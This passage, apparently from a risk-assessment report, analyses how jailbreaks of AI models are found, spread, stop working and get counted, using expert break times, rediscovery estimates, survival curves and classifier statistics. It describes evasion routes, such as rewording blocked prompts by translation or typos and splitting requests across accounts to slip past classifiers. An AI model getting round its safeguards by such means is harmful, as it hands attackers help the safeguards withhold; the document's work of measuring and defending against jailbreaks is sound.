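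The two times measure different activities, because the experts applied an already public technique to the earlier model but had to develop a new one for the later model. The comparison is good evidence that public techniques were no longer enough against the later model. It is weaker evidence of how long the safeguards would hold, because publishing the new technique could cut the seven hours to minutes for everyone else until the developer fixed the weakness. Saving seven hours would matter little to a government's hacking unit, but the published technique could be decisive for a novice, who the institute expects would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

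Xander Davies gives times for other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A headline that somebody broke a new model within minutes of its release may therefore be true even if nobody has broken the model for the requests its developer protects most.

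Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The published times don't show how much a second team's time would differ. The institute's experts have practised for years, so a fall in their times could mean that safeguards got worse or that the experts got better. They had still found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

Those times come from systems released by October 2025, before Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For newer models, developers publish other measures. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It later reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

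Such tests mainly show resistance to attacks that OpenAI can already produce. The security company Penligent describes one such attack that worked 10.0% of the time before OpenAI added mitigations and 0% afterwards, and warns against assuming that unknown attacks would also fail. OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks is private, so an outside assessor may call a technique new when OpenAI has known about it for months, and only OpenAI can correct the mistake.

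### Estimating independent rediscovery

If one team can find a technique in seven hours, another might find it too. When rediscovery is likely, keeping the technique confidential protects people less, and publishing it adds less risk.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works for techniques that two teams find separately:

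estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 techniques and team B finds 15, with 10 in common. Team A found 10 of team B's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all techniques, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different techniques between them, so about five remain. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

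The same counts give a rough rediscovery rate. Team B found 10 of team A's 20 techniques, so if team A keeps one of its techniques secret, a team like B has about a 50% chance of finding it with the same effort.

The estimate of 30 assumes that the teams worked independently, that every technique was equally easy to find, that the model did not change between the searches, and that the assessor can tell when two techniques are the same. Real teams read the same papers and forums, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If two teams agree to divide the work, their overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The estimate is also too high if the developer patches the model between searches, because team B can't find some of what team A found.

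Unequal difficulty causes the largest error. Suppose there are 100 techniques, 20 easy and 80 hard, and each team has a 70% chance of finding any easy one and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 18 techniques, 14 of them easy, and the two lists share 10. The formula then gives 18 × 18 ÷ 10, or about 32, when the true number is 100. The estimate leaves out most of the hard techniques, which are the ones for which secrecy is most useful. An assessor should treat the result as a minimum unless there is reason to think the teams avoided searching for the same kinds of techniques, and should calculate rediscovery rates for easy and hard techniques separately.

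### Does the comparison with software hold?

Security researchers have argued for years about how often two parties find the same software flaw, because the answer affects whether a government should report a flaw or keep it for spying. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 flaws and their attack code in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a secret stockpile of flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in *Taking Stock* (2017) and estimated that 15% to 20% are found independently at least twice within a year.

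The gap is probably due largely to the data. The RAND researchers used a collection of flaws that its holders had kept secret, while Herr and his co-authors used records from products, including web browsers, in which many people look for flaws and report them. Both estimates miss anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. The rate for jailbreaks will also depend on who is searching and how hard.

Neither percentage transfers directly to prompts. A software flaw sits in a particular piece of code, so two reports of it usually lead engineers to the same place, but jailbreaks have no such natural boundary. The two teams with 20 and 15 techniques might find only two matches when they compare their prompts closely, but ten when they compare them by type. The formula would give 150 in the first case and 30 in the second. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as the same technique before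 seeing the lists. Type is the better unit for estimating risk, since attackers can supply their own wording.

Jailbreak fixes also differ from software patches, which normally remove the flaw from every copy that receives them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but a fix aimed at one prompt may leave the mechanism usable in another. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so they can stay vulnerable, like software that nobody updates.

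The most useful lesson from the software research is that secrecy has a limited and measurable value. People probably rediscover jailbreaks often on weakly defended models, where a random search costs tens or hundreds of dollars, and less often where experts need hours to invent a technique. In the invented example, 5% of the 2,000 would-be attackers obtain the published technique. If 1% of them would have found it without publication, publication accounts for only the other 4%, and the expected number of extra attacks falls from 0.03 to 0.024. The 50% figure from the two expert teams would not apply here, because few would-be attackers search as well as an expert team.

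## Measuring how far a jailbreak spreads and how long it works

The invented example has assumed that 5% of the 2,000 would-be attackers obtain the published technique and that 30% of those get usable output. Both shares depend on what people do after publication. They have to see that the technique exists, obtain a working copy, try it and succeed, and some drop out at each stage. Suppose that 10% of the 2,000 see the technique, which makes 200 people. Half of those obtain a copy, 60% of the 100 with a copy try it, and half of the 60 who try it succeed:

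2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

That is the same 30 people as before, but an assessor can now look for evidence on each stage.

| Stage | Available data | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| See the technique | Views, reposts, press coverage | One person can produce many views, and most viewers intend no harm |
| Obtain a working copy | Copies on prompt-sharing sites, downloads, inclusion in tools | Many copies never worked, and defenders download tools too |
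| Try it | Developers' logs | A search for the published wording misses reworded versions, and researchers' tests resemble attacks |
| Succeed | Developers' logs, outside tests | Logs miss harmful answers that no classifier flagged, and an expert tester succeeds more often than a novice |

Views are the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed in June 2026 to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) blames that viral jailbreak for the model's suspension days later. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic confirmed that the ban stemmed from a different finding, by researchers at Amazon. If so, the government was worried about a jailbreak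 that had received less publicity.

People may also announce a jailbreak without giving a method. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security vendor ZeroFox, describes a Russian-language user of a dark-web forum who claimed, one day after Fable 5's release, to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). ZeroFox also found people offering jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on Telegram. Such offers suggest that sellers expect some demand, but they don't show that the jailbreaks work or that anyone bought one.

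A jailbreak's inclusion in a free tool is a stronger sign of reach, because users can then run it without understanding it. Download counts are still a poor measure of the number of attackers, because companies use such tools to test their own products and automated systems may download the same tool every day.

Only the developer of a hosted model can directly count jailbreak attempts on it, and nobody can count attempts on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer sees accounts rather than individual people, and usually can't tell what a user intends. Estimates of how rare jailbreaking is among all users also come from the developer's logs, but they don't measure how widely a jailbreak spreads among would-be attackers.

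### What the prompt-sharing sites showed in 2023

The most detailed public study of how jailbreaks spread, *Do Anything Now* (2023), is now old. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels. Three people checked 400 prompts and largely confirmed the labelling.

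The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the prompts until August 2023, but from September the websites supplied more than three quarters. This shift matters for the second stage because a working copy is easier to get from a site where users can search for prompts than from a chat server that requires an invitation.

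Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, which they called "communities". About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that users spread and adapt the prompts that work. That is plausible, but part of the difference arises because a cluster with more prompts is more likely to include a late one.

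Jailbreaks generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other in comments not to post the prompts publicly, so that developers would not notice them. A count of public copies would have missed this cluster for months while people were using it.

The researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and tried each prompt on 390 questions in 13 categories, five times per question. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The rate without a jailbreak was that high because some categories, such as political lobbying, hardly needed one. For illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.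 Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had stayed online for over 240 days.

A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, however. The researchers ran the same 55 prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
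| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Less popular jailbreaks held up slightly better. Among 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, the average success rate fell from 64.4% to 16.2%, but three prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. One possible reason is that OpenAI had seen these jailbreaks less often, which would make popularity a poor predictor of how long a jailbreak works.

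Later data are more useful for estimating how long jailbreaks work than how far they spread. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of AI security flaws, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the catalogue stayed the same and every jailbreak that worked on a later model had also worked on the earlier ones, 70% of those that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and about 8% still worked on Fable 5. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and 0DIN sells a scanner based on this kind of testing. The Fable 5 figure is also a minimum, because the suspension cut that test short.

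Neither 0DIN's test nor ZeroFox's report includes a count of the people who copied or tried a jailbreak. An assessor can check fairly easily whether the techniques of 2026 still work, but has to guess how many people use them unless the developer shares its logs.

### Estimating a lifetime

A technique's lifetime runs from publication until it stops working on a deployed model. To measure it, testers run the same requests on a fixed schedule, perhaps daily for two weeks and then weekly. They use the same number of tries and the same kind of account each time, and record the model version. They should also send a few harmless requests with the jailbreak attached. If the model refuses those too, the developer has probably blocked the jailbreak prompt itself.

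Testers need to define "stopped working" in advance, because chance alone can produce a run of failures. A technique that works on 10% of tries will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Over ten weekly tests of 20 tries each, it has a 73% chance of failing every try in at least one test, even if nothing has changed. Waiting for two such tests in a row before concluding that the technique has stopped working reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 12%.

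A survival curve combines the results for many jailbreaks. At each test date, the tester divides the number that have stopped working by the number still under test, and subtracts the result from 1. The share still working at time t is then the product of those figures up to t, a method that statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

share still working at t = product, over all tests up to t, of (1 − stopped ÷ still under test)

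Suppose testers follow 20 jailbreaks and five stop working in week 1, so 75% still work. The developer then retires the model used to test three of the others, which leaves 12 to follow. Four of those stop working in week 4, and the estimated share still working falls to 0.75 × 8/12, or 50%. Two of the last eight stop in week 8, which lowers the share to 0.5 × 6/8, or 37.5%. The median lifetime is four weeks. Counting the three jailbreaks that could no longer be tested as failures would have put the final share at 30% and made the developer's fixes look more effective than they were.

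This method assumes that jailbreaks that drop out of the test would have lasted about as long as the others. That assumption fails when a model leaves the market because of a jailbreak, as Fable 5 did. Testers also need to add jailbreaks to the sample as they are published. If they pick jailbreaks that are famous today, they will miss those that stopped working within a week, and the curve will overstate how long jailbreaks last.

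Testers should draw separate curves for the published wording and for the type of technique, because a filter may block only phrases from a popular prompt. Shen and colleagues saw signs of such a filter in November 2023, when GPT-3.5 refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. They then reworded the prompts automatically. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%, and adding typos to 5% of the words raised it to 38.8%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The original wordings had mostly stopped working, but the techniques still worked more than half as often as in March.

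Software developers make the same mistake. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes an attack on the programming language Ruby that chained together several existing pieces of code. The maintainers fixed enough pieces to break the published chain, and the researcher Luke Jahnke built a new one from the remaining pieces.

A broader filter catches more rewordings but also stops more legitimate work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but flags harmless programming requests more often than before. If 1% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts without being banned would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would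 block a variant designed to evade it.

The harm a jailbreak does depends on how long it works relative to how quickly people try it. Of the 60 people in the example who try it, suppose 30 do so in the first week, 15 in the second and 15 later. If a complete fix arrives after two weeks, 45 of them have already tried it, and about 22 have got usable output. The expected number of extra attacks falls only from 0.03 to about 0.023. A fix after two days would prevent far more. For the jailbreaks of 2023, a fix within three weeks would often have come before the prompts reached the websites, though not before they had circulated on Reddit and Discord.

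### How often attackers use published software flaws

Software security has much better records of what happens after a flaw is published, so it can provide a rough starting point. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had passed 4,000 published flaws for the year by October. Only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the catalogue of actively exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, or about one for every 150 published.

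The true share is probably different, because some of the 26 may be flaws from earlier years, attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, and the catalogue leaves out unconfirmed exploitation. The total has also grown because AI systems now find so many flaws. If they find another 4,000 that no attacker exploits, the share halves while the number of attacks stays the same. This problem is worse for jailbreaks, since anyone can generate thousands of trivial variants, which is another reason to count types of technique.

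Published averages of the time from disclosure to exploitation can also mislead, because they usually cover only flaws that somebody exploited. If attackers had used all 26 Microsoft flaws within a day, the average would be under a day, even though more than 99% of the 4,000 flaws would remain unexploited. A survival curve that includes every flaw would drop at first, showing the fast attacks, and then level off, showing how many flaws were never exploited.

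How soon and how widely attackers exploit a published flaw varies a great deal. In October 2026, details of a flaw in the web programming language PHP leaked a day before the planned announcement, and a researcher published a reconstruction before a patch existed. Hackaday, citing the internet company Akamai, reports that exploitation attempts began before most administrators knew there was anything to fix. It adds that AI tools have cut the time needed to turn published details into a working exploit to hours. But the attempts did not necessarily succeed, and researchers were still struggling at that point to prove that a complete attack was possible. In another case that autumn, attackers could reach a severe Linux flaw remotely, and one scan found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers. Roughly three weeks after the first fix, Hackaday had seen scanning for vulnerable machines but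 no mass exploitation.

Security teams use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes a daily score for each catalogued flaw, estimating the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. The model is trained on past flaws and records of observed attacks, using features such as the product affected, the age of the flaw and whether exploit code is public. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will try to exploit about two in every 100 flaws with a score of 0.02 within 30 days. The score covers attempts anywhere in the world, but does not measure whether they succeed or how much damage they do.

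A similar forecast for jailbreaks could use the number of copies of a technique, the skill it requires, whether tools include it, and its latest test results. However, the outcome data needed to train the forecast is missing. Developers would have to disclose whether their logs showed attempts to misuse each technique, including those techniques with no recorded attempts.

The comparison with software is inexact in several ways, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. A developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable to the flaw above about two weeks after the first fix. That should make jailbreaks on hosted models shorter-lived. But exploit code often needs work for each target, while a user can paste a jailbreak prompt into a chat window within seconds of finding it, so more of the people who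 obtain a jailbreak will probably try it. Finally, a successful software exploit gives an attacker some access to a victim's system, while a successful jailbreak yields only an answer or some other help, which the attacker still has to use. A figure such as 0.65% therefore can't be put into the chain as an estimate of harm from jailbreaks, but it is a useful warning that most published techniques may attract no serious attackers.

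### Publishing or withholding the method

Publishing a method lets outsiders check the claim and other developers test their own models. It can also force a slow developer to act, and it ends the advantage of people who share a technique privately, like the Discord users who kept theirs from developers. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, an interview with Pliny and a colleague, describes their 28-member hacking group as devoted to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security.

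The argument for withholding a jailbreak is that attackers can copy a prompt faster than a developer can fix the weakness behind it. Hackaday sums up Akamai's advice on software as "protect first, publish second". Whether publishing or withholding is safer depends largely on who already has the technique and how quickly the developer responds to a private report.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten would-be attackers already have a jailbreak. If a private report leads to a fix in 90 days, the total exposure is 10 × 90 = 900 attacker-days. If publication immediately gives the jailbreak to 100 more attackers but forces a fix in seven days, the total is 110 × 7 = 770, so publication does slightly less harm by this measure. But if a private report would lead to a fix in 14 days, the total without publication is only 10 × 14 = 140, and withholding is much better. The calculation treats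 all days alike, but an attacker who needs only one answer may get it in the first hour, which strengthens the case for withholding.

Publishing a jailbreak can't force a fix in downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It may help the developer train the next version, but a confidential report would do that too.

Researchers can also publish their findings without releasing the working attack. When details of a serious Java flaw leaked in November 2026, the security firm Calif went public early and published a technical account after the fixes came out, but withheld its exploits for specific applications, according to Hackaday. A jailbreak researcher could similarly publish success rates and the general type of technique, but send the prompt only to the developer. This works less well for a simple jailbreak, because a reader may be able to write a new prompt from a description of the method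 alone.

Some private channels exist for such reports. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. A researcher whose jailbreak works on many companies' models may still have to contact each developer that these arrangements don't cover, and may get no useful reply.

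A jailbreak claim is harder to check when the method is withheld. In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal technique that he was not releasing. He doesn't appear to have released it since, and nobody else appears to have tested it publicly, so outsiders can't confirm the claim or rule it out. Pliny's record of jailbreaking leading models makes the claim more credible than an anonymous one, but that record doesn't show how many requests the technique unblocks or whether the answers are correct.

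Someone who claims to have a working jailbreak can offer evidence without publishing the prompt. An independent tester could choose the requests, watch the holder run them on the deployed product and have experts grade the answers. The holder could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt that doesn't reveal its text. If the prompt came out later, anyone could confirm that the holder had it when they published the hash, but not that it worked at the time.

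Until such a test takes place, an assessor should treat the July technique as announced but not published. Few would-be attackers can have it unless it leaked or the holder shared it. The announcement may still have prompted others to look for something similar.

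## How rare jailbreak use is and what rarity shows

An assessor who can't count the would-be attackers who have a jailbreak may instead use the share of all users who try one, which is easier to find. That share is small, and some people conclude that the practical risk is small too. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) makes this argument about jailbreak prompts that its researchers found online and got working. The paper says that developing such prompts takes effort and that "normal ChatGPT users are unlikely to be harmed".

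The argument that jailbreaks do little total harm because few people use them needs three premises. Ordinary users must rarely try or encounter them. Would-be attackers must use them about as rarely as everyone else. Each person who uses one must do only a little harm.

The available data broadly support the premise about ordinary users. The premise about attackers is much less plausible, because attackers deliberately look for ways past the safeguards. Figures for all users can't show whether that premise is true. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, including the 2,000 would-be attackers from the earlier example. If 5% of the attackers use a jailbreak, that is about 0.08 attackers per million users. If all of them use it, that is 1.7 per million. A survey of all users would show the jailbreak to be extremely rare in both cases, although 20 times as many attackers use it in the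 second.

How much harm one user can do depends on the kind of harm. Each insult a jailbroken chatbot writes does little damage, so the total stays small unless many people ask for insults. But one capable person can break into a company or release a toxin, even if few others try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who each sustained hacking campaigns against several victims. The company thinks this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are evidence that such users exist but not of how common they are.

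Even a very low rate of jailbreak use can involve many people. If one in a million of a chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users uses a jailbreak, that is 1,200 people a week. Most of them may be hobbyists, researchers or people who want explicit fiction, so 1,200 is the most attackers there could be among them. If all 1,200 were attackers who got usable output, and the jailbreak raised each one's chance of success by 0.001, they would complete 1.2 extra attacks. This rate is reassuring for fraud but not for attacks that kill 1,000 people each, because 1.2 extra attacks would mean $60,000 in fraud losses or 1,200 deaths, using the earlier figures for the size of the harm.

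A falling rate of jailbreak use also needs careful interpretation, because harm may not fall as much as use does. If a popular jailbreak stops working and nine tenths of its users give up, harm falls by nine tenths only if those users were as dangerous as the ones who carried on, and casual users are probably the first to give up.

### What conversation data show

Most public data come from websites that offered free chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 messages from a demo of the open-weight model Vicuna, labelled for jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale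 Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six datasets, for a total of 2,224,629 conversations.

| Source | What counts as a jailbreak attempt | Share | Whom the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Use of one of seven well-known prompts | At most 0.63% of users | People on ChatGPT's own site, and users of private or reworded prompts |
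| Lin and colleagues | A human judgement that the user is trying to trick the chatbot | 1.75% of first messages | Nearly everyone who writes in another language than English, and anyone who works up to a request over several messages |
| Zheng and colleagues | Any user message that OpenAI's moderation tool flags | 2.3% to 22.8% of conversations, depending on the model | Most everyday users, since the site mainly attracted hobbyists and researchers |
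| Creo and colleagues | Any conversation in which the user's text scores as toxic | 5.0% of conversations | Most users of commercial products, and anyone who asks for something dangerous politely |

These shares differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Zheng and colleagues count a plain request for explicit content as an attempt, even if the user does not try to get around a safeguard. Their highest rate, for a larger version of Vicuna, is about ten times the rate for GPT-3.5 on the same website. Repeated prompts may explain some of that gap, because they did not remove duplicates and suspect that some users used scripts to submit batches of similar prompts.

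The human labels of Lin and colleagues come closest to the usual meaning of jailbreaking, but they are from two weeks in March and April 2023. To save work, the researchers also used an automated toxicity score to set aside 4,668 messages as almost certainly harmless, and the labellers did not read these. Any jailbreak with innocent wording in that group would be missing from the 1.75%.

The WildChat figure is a share of IP addresses, which Zhao and colleagues use as a stand-in for users. Adding up the users of the seven prompts gives 1,297 out of 204,736, or 0.63%, but the true share is lower if some people used more than one prompt. Use was also concentrated, much as Shen and colleagues found for prompt sharing. The most frequent prompt, written for sexual fiction, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of more than 18 times each. Counting conversations would therefore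 make jailbreaking look more widespread than counting people would.

In the WildChat data, sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. These conversations provide a good deal of evidence about why ordinary people jailbreak chatbots, but very little about attackers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted more toxic use than a site requiring registration would have, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) makes the same point about jailbreaks. The published rates are therefore probably too high for the general public. They may be too low for serious attackers, since someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a website that asks for permission to publish the conversation.

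Creo and colleagues took 89% of their conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so their study is not an independent check on these rates. They mainly studied whether jailbreaking takes sophistication. In a sample of 103,981 conversations, they compared normal ones with successful and unsuccessful jailbreak attempts on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a program can compress the text. They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower.

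Only three of the 36 comparisons exceeded 0.15, below which the researchers call a difference negligible. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means that text from a successful attempt was longer than normal text about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at roughly the complexity of ordinary conversation, and that developers face a problem with natural limits instead of an endless arms race.

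That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Because any toxic message counts as an attempt, the sample may consist largely of rude or sexual requests that use no jailbreak technique. Those would resemble ordinary conversation even if real jailbreaks were elaborate. Text complexity is also a poor measure of the skill behind a technique, since a short prompt can take an expert days to find and anyone can then paste it. Creo and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that researchers could publish more sophisticated techniques for laypeople to copy, which could upset the balance the study observed. Their results are therefore weak evidence that publishing a new technique is safe.

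### What AI companies publish

Companies have better data than any outside researcher, but the figures they publish rarely measure jailbreaking. The closest figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested a new set of Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic. The classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of that traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users, or about 19 more refusals.

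The flag rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05% after Anthropic built a more accurate classifier, so the drop is not evidence that attempts fell. Both figures also include false alarms. A developer partly chooses its flag rate, too. When Cunningham and colleagues compared earlier designs, they set the thresholds so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A flag rate measures how often the safeguard gets in customers' way, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but it is a poor estimate of how many people are trying to build weapons.

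Counts of banned accounts are even less useful. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year and, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), 690,000 in the half-year before that. The nearly eightfold rise in 2026 could reflect more users, better detection, a wave of automated sign-ups or more abuse. Anthropic bans people for breaking any of several sets of rules, including its rules on which countries it serves, and it doesn't publish the reasons for the bans or the total number of accounts. It also overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, so some of the banned users had done nothing wrong.

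Anthropic also studies how people use Claude with an internal tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, which groups similar conversations and summarises each group. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool uncovered coordinated misuse, such as someone using many accounts to generate spam. To protect privacy, Anthropic shows a topic only if it involves a minimum number of users or conversations. This rule is sensible, but it hides the kind of behaviour that one dangerous person would produce.

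In 2026 three institutions used the tool for what Anthropic believes were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Each team had about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, which connects other software to the model. The lack of API data matters most here because several of the hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted ran through automated agents or stolen API keys.

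### What finding no cases would prove

Suppose a researcher checks a random sample of conversations and finds no jailbreaks at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for large samples it works out at

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, finding no cases in one million conversations is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per million. If each of the 1.2 billion users had one conversation a week, there could be as many as 3,600 jailbroken conversations every week. With 250,000 conversations, the size of the samples in Anthropic's pilot, the upper limit is 12 per million.

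The rule assumes that the researcher would recognise every jailbreak in the sample. When Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their labelled messages, it caught only 10.5% of the jailbreaks, and Google's Perspective tool caught 1.2%. With a detection rate of 10.5%, a true rate of 1.75% would be measured as 0.18%, and finding no jailbreaks in a million conversations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 29 per million instead of 3. Both were 2023 tools built to find offensive language, not tricks. Newer detectors are probably much better, but an assessor needs to know what share of jailbreaks they catch before drawing any conclusion from a search that finds none.

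Sampling enough users to rule out a handful of attackers is hardly practical. In the example, 100 of the 1.2 billion users are attackers with the jailbreak. To have a 95% chance of including even one of them, a researcher would have to draw about 35 million users at random and check everything they wrote.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

A company can avoid sampling by running a detector on all its traffic, but then it has a different problem. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real jailbreak. The detector flags 90% of the real ones and 0.1% of all the others (its false-alarm rate). Among 100 million conversations, the results would be:

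| | Real jailbreaks | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |

Of the 100,899 flagged conversations, 900 (0.9%) are real jailbreaks. The detector classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are false because innocent conversations far outnumber jailbreaks.

Treating the 0.1% flag rate as the rate of jailbreaking would overestimate jailbreaking a hundredfold. If real jailbreaks doubled, the flag rate would rise only from 0.101% to 0.102%, which nobody would notice among the ordinary changes in what people talk about.

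The correction used earlier for a judge's mistakes also works here in principle, but the company must know the false-alarm rate extremely precisely. If it believed that rate to be 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate 12 jailbreaks per 100,000 conversations instead of 1. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations is more reliable. In a sample of 10,000, reviewers should find about 89 real jailbreaks, enough for a fair estimate of the share of flags that are correct.

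The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 0.05%. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, and the classifiers caught 90% of those, about 2% of the flags would be real. The true share could be higher or lower, since nobody outside the company knows how common such attempts are. But at that catch rate, the 0.05% sets a rough upper limit on real attempts of about 0.056% of traffic.

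### Why successful jailbreaks go uncounted

Reading the flagged conversations would not reveal the 100 jailbreaks that the detector missed, which are likely to include the ones that worked. In a product that uses classifiers to block answers, the same system counts attempts and stops them, so a technique that gets past it yields an answer and leaves no flag. The count therefore consists mostly of false alarms and failed attempts.

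The number of flagged attempts can fall because more attacks are succeeding. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, and the classifier flags and stops 950 of them, so 50 succeed. Then somebody publishes a better technique, and the classifier stops only 800 of the next month's 1,000. Successes have risen from 50 to 200, but an assessor who saw only the flags would see a 16% drop and think that attackers were losing interest.

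People who fail at a jailbreak also produce more conversations than people who succeed. If ten people fail 50 times each and ten others succeed on the first try, 98% of the conversations (500 of 510) are failures, although half of the people got what they wanted. A user can also split a task into harmless-looking parts and send them from different accounts, so no single conversation looks like a jailbreak.

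Analyses of public datasets can also miss harmful answers that contain no offensive language. Zhao and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if an automated tool finds the answer toxic, and by that standard the seven prompts succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time. The standard works for sexual or hateful text, but a calm, accurate explanation of how to break into a hospital's network could be counted as a failed attempt, or as a normal conversation in the data of Creo and colleagues.

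Nobody counts the use of downloaded open-weight models, and even a company's records of its own models can have large gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who were rating Claude's answers had access without the biological-weapons classifiers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so anyone looking for misuse would have to go back to the raw transcripts. An assessor could not have learned whether misuse occurred from a count of zero flags on those accounts.

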